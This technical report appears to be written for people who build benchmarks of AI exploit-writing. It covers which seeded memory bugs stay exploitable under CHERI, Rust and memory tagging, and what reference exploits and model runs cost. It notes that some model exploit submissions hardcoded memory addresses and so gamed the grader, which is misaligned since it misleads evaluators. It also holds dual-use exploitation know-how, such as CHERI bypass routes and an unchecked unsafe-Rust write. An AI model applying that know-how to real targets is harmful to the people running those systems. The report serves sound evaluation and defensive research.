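On CheriBSD, the sweep that disables old pointers runs only when the freed blocks waiting for reuse reach a set total size, because sweeping after every free would be too slow. An exploit that needs the allocator to reuse a freed block fails, but one that doesn't may still work. For example, if the goal is to read another user's password and a freed block still holds it, the attacker can read it through the old pointer before the sweep. roundofthree, a blogger who ran AIxCC's planted bugs in the web server nginx on CHERI, concludes that use-after-free bugs need case-by-case analysis for this reason. The blogger had written an exploit that ran code through the planted bugs, and judges that CHERI's protection against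 reuse would block it.

PICASSO, an earlier research design, removes the delay. It gives every allocation an identifier, and the processor blocks an old pointer as soon as the program frees the block it points to. PICASSO has about two million identifiers, compared with 16 memory tags, and the processor doesn't let two live allocations share one, so an attacker can't wait for a chance match.

Neither design protects the stack. If a function stores a pointer to one of its local variables somewhere else and then returns, the pointer still works when another function reuses that memory. Earlier CHERI work excluded such bugs as rare and "unlikely to be exploitable". Gülmez and colleagues disagree and cite recent stack vulnerabilities rated medium to high severity. An evaluator should not rely on the earlier opinion to declare a seeded stack bug impossible to exploit.

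FRESCO gives each function call that needs protection its own identifier and disables it when the function returns. Its developers built it in an emulator and on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that can act as a new processor. They report that it stopped use-after-free, double frees and uses after return in a standard test suite and in known vulnerabilities. It slowed standard processor benchmarks by about 4% and two databases by roughly 10–14%. These results don't apply to a challenge on standard CheriBSD, which lacks FRESCO's hardware. FRESCO also tracks whole function calls, so it does not separate two variables that use the same stack memory at different times within one call.

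### Leftover data, confused types and logic errors

CHERI, like memory tagging, allows a program to read its own uninitialised memory, so a challenge that requires only reading leftover data may remain solvable. Compiler settings that clear memory before use can prevent this, and so can proposed extensions to CHERI. Leftover CHERI capabilities are more dangerous than leftover numbers because they are valid pointers that an attacker may be able to use.

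In a type confusion, the program treats one kind of object as another. The processor checks a pointer's validity, bounds and permissions, but not whether it points to the kind of object the program expects. It stops the program from using a number as a pointer, because the number lacks the validity bit, but it doesn't stop the program from mistaking one number for another. If the invented server treated a user's message as an account record of the same size, a byte chosen by the user could serve as the administrator mark.

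Exploiting a logic error requires no invalid memory access, so the forgotten backup command on the invented server would expose the secret file on CHERI just as it does elsewhere. Race conditions and missing permission checks in a kernel can also stay exploitable. CHERI can divide a program into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot reach the others. But compartments make a challenge unsolvable only if what the attacker needs is outside the compartment with the bug.

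### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019. It concluded that CHERI, in its state at the time and combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. CHERI researchers later summarised the analysis with a range of 30% to 70%, depending on how a system uses CHERI.

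The assessment was theoretical, so the figures are judgements about the bugs, not results from attacking each one. If an evaluator seeded 100 bugs with the same mix, CHERI would fail to stop 30 to 70 of them. Other defences or the details of the program could still make some of those unexploitable.

Joly and colleagues also ran CheriBSD in an emulator and developed exploits for several security issues, using CheriBSD itself and the browser engine QtWebKit. They praise CHERI's protection against overflows but say that it needs more work on use-after-free and type confusion. Their exploits show that some bugs were exploitable on a CHERI system in 2020. An evaluator could base a reference exploit on them but would have to rerun it on the current software, because the protection against use-after-free has since changed.

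Results could also differ on real chips. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) described the first boards with Arm's Morello processor as a chance to evaluate CHERI more deeply than an emulator had allowed. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024) describe two industrial CHERI processors, Morello and Microsoft's CHERIoT.

### The Cambridge missions

The Cambridge exercises come close to a set of seeded challenges with known answers. They include short lessons and five "missions", each with a seeded bug and a success condition. The first three missions use small purpose-built programs, and the last two restore old bugs to the FreeBSD kernel.

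| Mission | Seeded bug | The team's answer for CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | A 25,000-byte buffer overflows towards a function pointer | None: the solver must exploit it or explain why that is impossible |
| Uninitialised stack | A function pointer takes its value from memory that held the attacker's bytes | "Should be non-exploitable", with or without stack clearing |
| Use-after-free | The program keeps pointers to freed objects | The team believes that the sweeps close every route |
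| Kernel timer | A system call from 2009 fails to check a number | None |
| Network file system | The kernel reads or writes out of bounds when it handles a packet (2018) | None |

Watson, Davis and colleagues confirmed in advance that the ordinary versions of the purpose-built programs were exploitable. This rules out a broken bug as the reason for a failure on CHERI, but they did not prove their expected answers for the CHERI versions.

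The use-after-free mission is the most useful for an evaluator. According to the mission description, a few routes to an exploit exist on CHERI, but the sweeps are believed to either block them or make them harmless. A setting at program startup turns the sweeps off, but the rules disqualify attempts that use it. An evaluator could develop an exploit with the sweeps off, then rerun it with them on to learn whether they block it.

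The kernel missions look most like modern AI benchmarks. The solver must make the kernel run a special function with a particular number, and the system counts partial and full successes separately. In the timer mission, the attacker starts as an ordinary user and may not use the kernel debugger or other administrative tools. Both bugs let an attacker gain kernel privileges on ordinary FreeBSD, but they depend on out-of-bounds accesses, which a fully converted kernel should stop. The missions are therefore probably unsolvable on CHERI, though the team does not say so. An evaluator would have to check whether the bugs have any other effect that an attacker could use.

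### DARPA's bug bounty

The team prepared the kernel used in these two missions for a much larger test, DARPA's Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). This bug bounty ran from July to October 2020 and invited outside researchers to attack CHERI and other experimental secure processors. DARPA (2020) describes the CHERI target as a voter registration system with artificial voter data, running on a version of FreeBSD. According to SecurityWeek, the planted vulnerabilities came from common classes such as buffer errors and information leaks.

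DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found 10 valid vulnerabilities across all the processors, seven critical and three high in severity. The planted bugs were exploitable on unprotected processors. But most of the reports did not come from the planted bugs, because the researchers could also write their own vulnerable programs and use them to try to get past the protections. DARPA gives no separate total for CHERI.

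Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, a participant's account, describes two successful attacks on CHERI. The first exploited a memory allocator that, when a program enlarged a block, failed to clear a small area that could contain capabilities for a much larger region. The second used a kernel function that did not check the bounds of a program's buffer before writing to it. The researcher demonstrated both attacks with specially written vulnerable programs.

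In both cases, the software around the processor granted too much access or failed to respect the bounds. The researcher did not defeat the processor's own checks. An evaluator who argues that CHERI makes a seeded overflow impossible to exploit therefore has to check the allocator and the kernel functions that the program calls, as well as the faulty line. The exact version also matters, because the development teams quickly responded to the reports with fixes.

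FETT's failures are weak evidence about any one planted bug. The 13,000 hours average about 22 hours per researcher, spread over several processors and many bugs, and DARPA does not say how long anyone spent on each bug. DARPA also paid for successful attacks, so a researcher had good reason to leave a difficult planted bug and look for an easier route.

The results are better evidence that the protections have no easy, general bypass, because hundreds of researchers had a financial reason to find one. They also support an existing structural argument. If an analysis shows that a planted overflow cannot leave its buffer, and many researchers fail to exploit it, the analysis is less likely to be wrong.

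### What formal proofs rule out

Parts of such an argument can rest on mathematical proof. Researchers can use a formal description of a processor, which specifies exactly what each instruction does, to prove that no sequence of instructions creates a CHERI capability from plain data. They can also prove that a program cannot widen the bounds or permissions it already has, except through controlled transfers to code with other permissions. *A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification* (Park, Pai and Melham, 2022) notes that formal descriptions exist for all CHERI instruction sets.

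These proofs rule out any challenge that can be solved only by turning the attacker's bytes into a working pointer. Attacks that change a number or misuse a genuine pointer already in the program remain possible. The proofs apply to the formal description, so a design or manufacturing error in the chip could still break the guarantee.

Proofs about the C language cover more of a program's behaviour, but an evaluator must check how the proof's memory model differs from the real target. Park and colleagues proved properties of a memory model for fully converted C programs. Their model records freed blocks, so it reports a use-after-free that the hardware would miss. An evaluator who took that report to mean the hardware stops the access could wrongly declare a solvable challenge impossible.

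For a whole program, the compiler, allocator and kernel also have to behave correctly. FRESCO's design, for instance, assumes a trusted compiler and an allocator that sets the right bounds. The allocator fault in FETT shows how the second assumption can fail. Part of FRESCO's compiler analysis has a machine-checked proof, but this does not prove that every program compiled with FRESCO is secure.

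### When a crash or a hardware fault counts

CHERI often turns a dangerous access into a crash. On the invented server, one overlong name would crash the process before the overflow reached the account record. The challenge would be impossible if the attacker had to read the secret file, but easy if the attacker only had to take the server offline. The server restarts after a second, but the attacker could keep it offline by sending the name repeatedly.

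Not every blocked access causes a crash, however. In another exercise from the University of Cambridge, the kernel hits a CHERI fault while copying data for a program. The kernel returns an error, and the program continues. The outcome can also depend on the CheriBSD version. Since version 25.03, CheriBSD by default stops a program that frees the same block twice, whereas earlier versions hid the error. A seeded double free may therefore count as a denial of service only on 25.03 or later.

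A crash may also have nothing to do with the seeded bug. Park and colleagues give an example of a C program that copies a pointer to an unaligned address and back. This works on an ordinary machine, but on CHERI the copy clears the pointer's validity bit, and the program stops when it uses the pointer. A patched control would crash the same way, so the evaluator could tell that the seeded bug was not the cause.

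The rules also have to state whether the attacker may cause hardware faults. Schreyer's master's thesis, *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), simulated such attacks in an emulator. Flipping one or two well-chosen bits, or making the processor skip a check, was enough for overflows, use-after-free and attacks that took control of a program. The emulator placed every fault exactly, so one or two bit flips is a minimum, and an attacker on a real chip might need many attempts.

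CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its guarantees, so these results count only if the challenge allows such attacks. A rule against physical access may not exclude all fault attacks, since Schreyer points out that software alone can cause some faults, for example through Rowhammer. If the rules permit fault attacks, the evaluator needs a reference exploit on the real chip, because an ordinary emulator does not reproduce these faults.

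### AI systems and CHERI

Two pieces of work connect AI systems with CHERI, but neither measures whether a model can exploit a CHERI target. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* concerns CVE-2026-4747, a bug that a language model found in FreeBSD. CheriBSD contains the same faulty code, so researchers could test CHERI's protection against it. The result covers only CHERI's effect on that one bug.

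The other is the work on AIxCC's bugs in nginx. It could be a good starting point for a test of models, because the BSDCan speakers recorded separately whether CHERI traps each bug and whether CHERI mitigates it. An evaluator would still need a reference exploit for any bug that appears to stay exploitable. The speakers also found two more bugs, one of them exploitable, that the contest's authors had probably introduced by accident. A model could solve a challenge through one of these, so the patched control would have to fix only the seeded bug.

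## Which seeded bugs stay exploitable in Rust programs

A processor with memory tagging or CHERI makes the same checks whichever line of source code a memory access comes from. Rust's protection comes mostly from the compiler and varies from line to line, so a mistake that is harmless in one function can be exploitable in another.

Suppose a programmer rewrites the invented server in Rust and gives each user 32 one-byte settings, numbered 0 to 31. A user switches one on by sending its number. The function below should reject numbers above 31, but the evaluator has left out that check.

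```rust
fn switch_on(settings: &mut [u8], number: usize) {
    settings[number] = 1;
}
```

In this safe Rust version, the compiled program compares the number with the length of the list, so if a user sends 34, the program panics before it writes anything. The attacker can at most interrupt the service. The evaluator then plants the same mistake in unsafe Rust.

```rust
fn switch_on(settings: &mut [u8], number: usize) {
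    unsafe { *settings.get_unchecked_mut(number) = 1; }
}
```

`get_unchecked_mut` skips the comparison, so the number 34 changes the third byte after the settings. If the account record comes next and is laid out as in the C version, that byte is the administrator mark. The user can then become an administrator with one message, without guessing the check number, so this bug is easier to exploit than the original C overflow.

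Putting code in an `unsafe` block does not by itself remove the protection. Vander Stoep (2025), writing for Google's Android team, calls it a common misconception that unsafe blocks turn off most of Rust's checks. If the evaluator had only put the first version's line inside an unsafe block, the program would still panic, and every model would fail a challenge that looks exploitable in the source code.

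A debugging build can check the number even in the second version and stop the program, while a release build normally omits that check. Rust doesn't guarantee that a record's fields stay in the order the programmer wrote them, so a new compiler version could move the administrator mark. A reference exploit that sends 34 would then fail until someone corrected the number.

Safe Rust doesn't stop every indexing mistake. If the server kept all users' administrator flags in one list, a wrong but in-bounds index could change another user's flag. The program would not panic, and the challenge could be solvable without any unsafe code.

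Rust programs also call C libraries, and the Rust compiler doesn't check the code inside them. If the server passed each name to a C function that copied 40 bytes into a 32-byte block, the overflow would corrupt memory as before, even though most of the target is safe Rust.

Finally, the compiler may accept safe code that it should reject, or Rust's standard library may contain a mistake in its unsafe code. Such a *soundness hole* lets a program corrupt memory even if it has no unsafe code of its own. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) cites a Microsoft team that found examples in the standard library. The patched control is harder to make for a challenge built on a soundness hole, because a new compiler that closes the hole may also move other parts of the program.

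### Reaching the flaw from outside

Evaluators who would rather restore a real bug can look in the RustSec database, which lists known flaws in Rust packages (crates). According to *deepSURF* (2025), about 27% of the database's entries involve memory corruption from misused unsafe Rust.

But many reported flaws are in functions that corrupt memory only if a program calls them in a particular way. The unsafe version of `switch_on` has such a flaw, because the compiler lets any caller pass any number. If the only caller in the finished server rejects numbers above 31, the flaw remains but no attacker can use it.

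Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 16 widely used crates, most of which give Rust programs access to C or C++ libraries. The agents found 225 cases of undefined behaviour, in which a program breaks the language's rules and may do anything, including corrupt memory.

One case is in ssh2, a crate for encrypted remote logins. A function returns text from memory that the underlying C library frees the next time the program calls the function. A program with no unsafe code therefore reads freed memory if it prints the first result after a second call, but not if it calls the function only once.

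Momeu and Sen warn that "soundness is not exploitability" and that most of their findings need a program that misuses the crate in a specific way. In the largest group, with 66 cases, a length, an index or a similar value crosses between the two sides unchecked. In a finished program, that value may be a constant the attacker can't change.

Other findings may give an attacker little even when a program reaches them. In 21 cases, two parts of a program access the same memory in a combination Rust forbids, but Momeu and Sen note that such violations don't corrupt memory with current compilers. In git2, a crate for the version-control system Git, two threads can use the same data at once. A detection tool reported this in all ten test runs, but without the tool the program finished normally. An exploit would need the right timing and a result the attacker could use.

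The agents also found 15 flaws in the Linux kernel's interfaces for Rust code, 11 of which involve undefined behaviour. Each can be triggered only by kernel code that uses the interface in a specific way, and Momeu and Sen have not shown that an ordinary program can reach any of them. If an evaluator built a challenge from one of these flaws and started the attacker as an ordinary user, the attacker might be unable to reach the bug.

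To show that an attacker can trigger the flaw, the evaluator needs an input to the finished program, sent from the attacker's starting position, that reaches the flaw with values the attacker controls. A small test program that triggers the flaw isn't enough, because its author wrote the unusual caller, and the finished program may not contain one like it.

An evaluator could also write the missing caller, which may make the challenge solvable. A model's success would then show that it can exploit the invented program, but not that real programs using the crate are at risk.

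### An overflow stopped by Android's allocator

Even when an attacker can reach a bug in unsafe Rust, the allocator may make it impossible to exploit. In November 2025, Vander Stoep described CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images. Google found the bug before it reached a public release. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely.

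Google nevertheless judged that the bug was not exploitable with Scudo, Android's default allocator. Scudo puts *guard pages*, memory that a program may not access, around the blocks that its secondary allocator hands out for large requests. The linear overflow wrote continuously past the end of its block, so it hit a guard page and crashed the program before reaching anything useful. Vander Stoep describes the protection as deterministic, so an attacker would gain nothing by trying again.

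This is a structural argument from the product's maker, and an evaluator can check each of its conditions. The overflow has to be linear, because a write at an index the attacker chooses, as in the unsafe version of `switch_on`, could skip the guard page. The block also has to come from the secondary allocator. If an attacker could supply an image that made the program request a small block instead, there might be no guard page next to it.

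The target must also use Scudo. Many Android devices do, including Google's Pixel phones, but Google is still working with its partners to make it mandatory. If an evaluator rebuilt the decoder on a system with another allocator, Google's verdict would no longer apply, even though the Rust source was identical. Google doesn't report an exploit on any other allocator either, so the challenge would be unverified.

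An evaluator has few real bugs to choose from. By Vander Stoep's figures, this bug was the only potential memory-safety vulnerability Google had found in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single bug and excludes any not yet found, but a few more would not close the gap.

Guard pages also stopped attempts to exploit an older bug, though the reason is less clear in that case. The bug was in Firecracker, Amazon's *virtual machine monitor*, a Rust program that runs virtual machines and isolates them from each other. In 2019, its maintainers reported that a malicious virtual machine, or guest, could read and write the monitor's memory just past the end of the guest's own memory. They expected this to usually cause a crash but could not rule out code execution.

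Solar Designer (2022), in *CVE-2019-18960*, reports that Valentina Palmiotti and colleagues at the security company Grapl tried to exploit this Firecracker bug and ran into guard pages, some of unknown origin. Solar Designer suggests finding out where these pages come from and whether they appear reliably on every platform. Google identified the part of the allocator that stopped the CrabbyAVIF overflow, but nobody had yet traced all of Firecracker's guard pages to their source. The pages might have been missing on another machine, so this bug is better classed as unverified than as unexploitable.

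Severity scores don't separate the two cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-18960* (2019) gives the Firecracker bug 9.8 out of 10, but three years later the specialists had not produced an exploit for it.

### Mythos Preview and the virtual machine monitor

A model has also failed on a bug of this kind. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a bug that the model found in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The paper does not name the program because its developers had not yet fixed the bug. The bug is in one of the program's unsafe operations and lets a malicious guest write to the monitor's memory.

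Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could easily crash the host process with the bug and could conceivably use it in a longer attack. But Mythos Preview did not produce a working exploit. They don't report how many attempts it made, how much time it had or which defences hindered it.

The published result has several possible explanations. The write may never reach anything useful, perhaps because of a guard page. The exploit may need a second bug that leaks memory addresses. Or an exploit may exist that the model could not find. Because the result fits all three, it can't be used to measure the model's skill or as evidence that the bug is unexploitable.

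On the same day, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a notice about a new out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. This may be the same bug, but neither company's account confirms it.

Either way, whether the bug can be exploited depends on the configuration. According to the notice, the bug is in an optional way of connecting virtual devices, which is off by default. The attacker must already have full control of the guest, and running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. With the default connection, the attacker can't reach the bug. With the optional one but none of the further conditions, a crash may be the worst outcome. An evaluator could therefore plant this bug in three Firecracker targets and reach a different conclusion about solvability for each.

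An evaluator could narrow down the cause of a failure the same way as on a tagged phone, by removing one obstacle at a time, such as the guard pages or the need to discover memory addresses. Guessing the cause from the source code is riskier. Anthropic gives an example from FreeBSD, a C target, where the source code suggested that stack canaries would block an overflow. The compiler had not added a canary to the affected function, and the team noticed this only because Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit.

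### Few Rust exploits to borrow

Public tests that require a model to write an exploit for a Rust target are hard to find, and so are expert exploits that could serve as references. Most recent work on AI and Rust security is about finding bugs. For example, *deepSURF* uses a language model to improve automated testing of Rust libraries, and *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026) uses several models to detect memory errors in incomplete Rust code.

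*RustMizan* (2026) comes closest to a ready-made collection, with 42 real memory-safety vulnerabilities from the RustSec database packaged as programs that compile. It tested whether four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could classify each program as vulnerable or not, identify the type of flaw and locate the faulty functions and lines. They classified 56–65% of the programs correctly, not far above chance, and scored about 20% on locating the exact lines. None of the tasks required an exploit. The paper's comparison with related work lists exploit writing only among tests for other languages.

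An evaluator could still turn some of these programs into exploit challenges. The patched versions available for 35 of the 42 vulnerabilities could serve as controls. *RustMizan* also offers most of the vulnerabilities in reduced forms, the smallest containing only the faulty function and the code it needs to compile. The reduced forms are unsuitable because they leave out the callers that determine whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

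### Logic flaws as substitute challenges

An evaluator who can't find an exploitable memory bug may instead plant a *logic flaw*, a mistake in the program's rules that involves no forbidden memory access. For instance, the Rust version of the invented server could send the secret file to any logged-in user without checking the administrator mark. This code would compile without unsafe Rust because the compiler doesn't check who should be allowed to read the file.

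Real Rust programs have such flaws. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27211* describes one in Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine monitor. In certain configurations, a malicious guest can overwrite the header of its own virtual disk and then read any host file that the monitor's process can read, without corrupting memory.

A planted logic flaw is usually easy to verify. On the invented server, the reference exploit is a single request for the secret file. It doesn't depend on memory layout, tags or the allocator, so it works every time on any build that keeps the flaw. The control build is patched with one permission check, and the same request should fail there.

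Anthropic finds logic flaws harder to confirm than memory errors when a model reports them in real programs. A tool such as AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, but no tool can do this for a logic flaw, because someone first has to decide what the program should allow. In a challenge, however, the evaluator has already decided this by planting the flaw and writing the success condition. The rules must still be clear, or a model may use an intended feature and the grader will count it as an exploit.

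To solve such a challenge, a model has to understand what the program should permit and find a request that breaks that rule. It doesn't have to turn a corrupted byte into a useful primitive or get past an allocator. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found many logic flaws in web applications, including complete login bypasses, but did not finish an exploit for the virtual machine monitor. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model's success with one kind of flaw is a poor predictor of its success with the other.

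An evaluator can test what a Rust challenge measures by planting the same flaw in a C version of the target. If the same exploit works on both, the challenge measures nothing specific to Rust, and solving it is not evidence of whether a model could exploit a memory bug in a Rust program.

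## What a reference exploit costs

Nobody has published the cost of a reference exploit for a seeded bug on a target with memory tagging, CHERI or Rust. An evaluator planning a budget has to work from related figures, such as the hours spent on web bugs, the rewards for browser exploits, the week one company spent on a protected Mac and the price of running AI models.

### Hours per exploit

The clearest labour figures come from two benchmarks of ordinary software. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built challenges from 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. Each took 5 to 24 person-hours, including application setup, so the full set would have taken 200 to 960. The team worked from a published exploit where there was one, and otherwise from the bug's description and patch.

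Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report in *BountyBench* that each system or task they added took up to tens of hours. Much of that time went on work surrounding the exploit. They installed the software, filled its databases and worked out steps missing from the original bug report. They then turned those steps into a program that ran in the agent's environment. They also checked or wrote a patch, added tests of normal functions, and reviewed each other's work at every stage.

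Both figures probably understate the cost of an exploit on a protected target. Lee and Brumley describe a web exploit as essentially a single step, whereas exploiting a memory bug usually requires a series of primitives. Zhu and colleagues left out vulnerabilities they couldn't reproduce, so their range excludes the hours spent on those.

When few bugs are exploitable, failed attempts can account for most of the hours needed to produce a reference exploit. Suppose an expert gives up on a bug after 40 hours, and successful exploits take 25 hours on average. If half the bugs yield an exploit, there is one failure for every success, and each reference exploit takes 65 hours in total. If only one bug in ten does, there are nine failures for every success, and the total rises to 385 hours, 360 of them spent on failed attempts.

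DARPA's bug bounty on experimental processors is a rare case where the published hours include time spent on failed attempts. Researchers spent more than 13,000 hours and found 10 valid vulnerabilities, or about 1,300 hours for each. Because they could choose their own route of attack, this figure doesn't measure the time needed to exploit an assigned bug on CHERI.

### Settings, repeat runs and upkeep

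Each protection setting may need its own exploit, because an exploit written with a protection off may rely on a step that the protection blocks. Of the 120 bugs that GPT-5.5 exploited in ExploitGym with defences off, 99 would each need a new exploit for the protected build, if such an exploit exists. Wang and colleagues explain that even a new version of the Linux kernel or a changed option can require a different strategy. Google's v8CTF pays a separate reward for exploiting each V8 bug on each deployed version.

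An evaluator can save work by starting with the strictest setting. An exploit that gets past every protection may also work with some of them off, but the evaluator needs to rerun it to check, because a setting can change where things are in memory. For example, pointers in a fully converted CHERI program are twice as large as ordinary ones, so an exploit that depends on the distance between two objects would need new offsets.

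Repeat runs take up machines and people's time. Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* reports that in 2023 v8CTF required an average running time under five minutes and a success rate of at least 80%. An evaluator needs 14 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an exploit works at least 80% of the time. If each run takes five minutes and someone then needs ten minutes to reset a phone, the test occupies that phone for three and a half hours. The evaluator has to repeat the test for every setting.

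Freezing a target means fewer repairs later but requires storage. Lee and Brumley keep nine builds of V8 for each bug, and each bug's environment takes up about 80 gigabytes. Their 41 environments would need about 3.3 terabytes if they shared no files.

Some repairs are unavoidable because the success condition or the protection changes. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes two revisions of CVE-Bench after its release. The first corrected faults in the evaluation, and the second stopped accepting a file upload as success and required the attacker to run code. A reference exploit that only uploaded a file would no longer prove its challenge solvable, so someone would have to extend it. Calif notes that Apple keeps strengthening the protection on its systems, so a challenge that follows the latest macOS may need a new exploit after any update.

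### Rewards and Calif's five days

v8CTF paid $10,000 for a valid exploit in 2023, and Lee and Brumley cite the same amount from its rules in May 2026. It would be a mistake to read this as the labour cost of a V8 exploit. A researcher who adapts an old exploit in a day earns as much as one who works for two months, and anyone who submits second for the same bug and version earns nothing. Researchers can also skip bugs that look hopeless, while an evaluator's expert has to try the bug that the evaluator seeded.

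Rewards also depend on more than the work of writing the exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud* reports that a researcher who also discovered the bug could earn up to $180,000 more. For each of the 40 bugs in BountyBench, a company paid the person who reported it between $10 and $30,485, mainly for finding the bug.

Google's kvmCTF program rewards attacks on the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and it bases the rewards on the damage an attacker could do. In 2023, Google offered $14,999 for disabling the host machine, $24,999 for reading its memory, $34,999 for writing to its memory and $99,999 for a complete escape from the virtual machine. The reward for an escape was almost three times the reward for a memory write, but that doesn't mean an escape takes three times as long to develop.

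Google also pays partly for information. Its *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) explains that Google learned which parts of the Linux kernel attackers exploit most by rewarding exploits of known bugs. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer up to $100,115 for getting past MiraclePtr, a Chrome protection against use-after-free. That reward is for a new bypass, which might work on many bugs and so could be worth far more to Google than an exploit for one assigned bug.

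The same caution applies to rewards from kernelCTF and Apple, and an evaluator who quotes them should use the amounts in the current rules. Private-market prices reflect labour costs even less closely, because the buyer may also be paying for secrecy and for an unpatched bug.

An evaluator could offer a reward for each seeded bug and pay only for working exploits, so outside researchers would bear the cost of failed attempts. But if nobody claimed a reward, the evaluator wouldn't know whether anyone had tried, and the challenge would stay unverified.

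The closest thing to a published labour figure for a memory-tagged target comes from Calif's work on Memory Integrity Enforcement. The company took about five days to get from finding its two bugs to a polished exploit. It names three people, who worked with Mythos Preview, but doesn't give their hours. They would have spent 120 person-hours if each worked eight hours a day, or 210 if each worked 14. The true total could be lower, since one of them joined two days after the discovery.

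Those five days don't include the team's earlier work. Calif had been exploring how AI could help build exploits that work despite memory tagging, and between March and late July it reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple. An arbitrary seeded bug might take the same team much longer to exploit, or might not be exploitable at all.

### What a model's exploit costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5's successful runs in ExploitGym cost $22.99 on average, but an evaluator who wants reference exploits has to pay for the failed runs too, because nobody knows beforehand which runs will succeed. GPT-5.5 attempted 898 challenges at an average of $34.55, or about $31,000 in total. It solved 120 of them, so the total cost per solved challenge was $259, about 11 times the average cost of a successful run.

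The table applies the same calculation to every model for which Wang and colleagues report costs, with defences off.

| Model | Average successful run | Average of all runs | Total cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
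| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

The models with the cheapest successful runs cost the most per solved challenge when failed runs are included. GLM-5.1's successful runs cost less than $4 each, but it solved only four challenges, so almost all the money spent on it went to failed runs.

Exploits that work with the defences on cost even more. The $31,000 spent on GPT-5.5 produced only 21 of them, at about $1,480 each, and the reruns with defences on would add to that.

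Lee and Brumley got similar results with all of V8's deployed defences on. Mythos Preview's runs cost $203.93 on average. Three runs on each of 41 bugs cost about $25,100 in total, or roughly $1,390 for each of the 18 bugs on which it ran code. On one of those bugs it succeeded in all three runs at a median cost of $43, but $43 per challenge would be far too small a budget.

Using OpenAI's own command-line tool, GPT-5.5 exploited one V8 bug to run code, in a run that cost $17.80. All 123 runs together cost about $1,230 and produced no other complete exploit.

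Spending more on each run doesn't always produce more exploits. Mythos Preview's second set of runs, with occasional prompts to continue or wrap up, cost an average of $298.59 each, but the model achieved code execution on only 16 bugs. That comes to about $2,300 per solved challenge.

A long failed attempt can use a lot of computing without showing whether the challenge can be solved. Suiche's agent worked on Calif's two bugs for 43 hours, used an estimated 8.8 million tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge), and spent two days on a single obstacle. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but spent some time reviewing its progress and telling it when it had reached a dead end.

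These prices can change quickly. Lee and Brumley halved their cost per run, without affecting the scores, by sending requests directly to the model providers instead of through an intermediary.

### Checking a model's exploit

Experts took 5 to 24 hours per challenge in *CVE-Bench*, which would cost $750 to $3,600 at an assumed $150 an hour. That range overlaps with the models' cost per solved challenge, but the two figures don't show whether experts or models would be cheaper on a memory-tagged phone. The experts worked on web bugs, some with published exploits, and their hours include setting up the target, whereas the models worked on memory bugs in targets already set up for them.

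Models can probably take over much of the exploit writing for ordinary web targets. *CyberEvolver* lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 on 34 of the 40 original CVE-Bench tasks, though that version had known faults. In 2025, the best agent in BountyBench exploited 67.5% of the bugs within three attempts. Zhang and colleagues point out that exploiting a benchmark's bugs is much the same work as writing an exploit for a new task, and that the main difficulty is checking the result.

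An expert still has to confirm that the model's exploit uses the seeded bug, works reliably with the intended protection on, and doesn't depend on anything an attacker couldn't know. Automated checks can reduce this work. Wang and colleagues' two AI judges agreed on 294 of 313 flag captures, which left 19 for people to settle. But both judges can make the same mistake, so people should also check a sample of the cases where the judges agree.

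In Lee and Brumley's main runs, an automatic audit found 429 submissions with hardcoded memory addresses. Their grader had already rejected all of them because it changed the memory layout between rounds. An evaluator whose grader doesn't change the layout would have to catch such exploits by hand or in repeat runs.

Checking the results can cost more than the computing. If an expert spends two hours checking each of GPT-5.5's 120 successes, at $150 an hour, that adds $300 to the $259 computing cost for each challenge.

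Using a model to verify challenges also affects the scores. If an evaluator keeps only the challenges that Mythos Preview has solved, Mythos Preview will start with a nearly perfect score on the finished test. That score would be a poor measure of its skill, although other models' failures would still be informative.

### When the expert runs out of time

Suppose an expert has spent the full 40 hours on a seeded bug in a memory-tagged build and has no exploit. The evaluator can drop the challenge, weaken the protection, choose another bug, or keep the challenge and label it unverified.

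Dropping a challenge that the expert could not exploit in 40 hours keeps the test easy to interpret, because every remaining challenge has a known solution. But the test then contains only bugs that this expert could exploit in that time, which makes bugs on tagged targets look more exploitable than they are. Publishing the number of dropped challenges and the hours spent on each would let readers allow for this.

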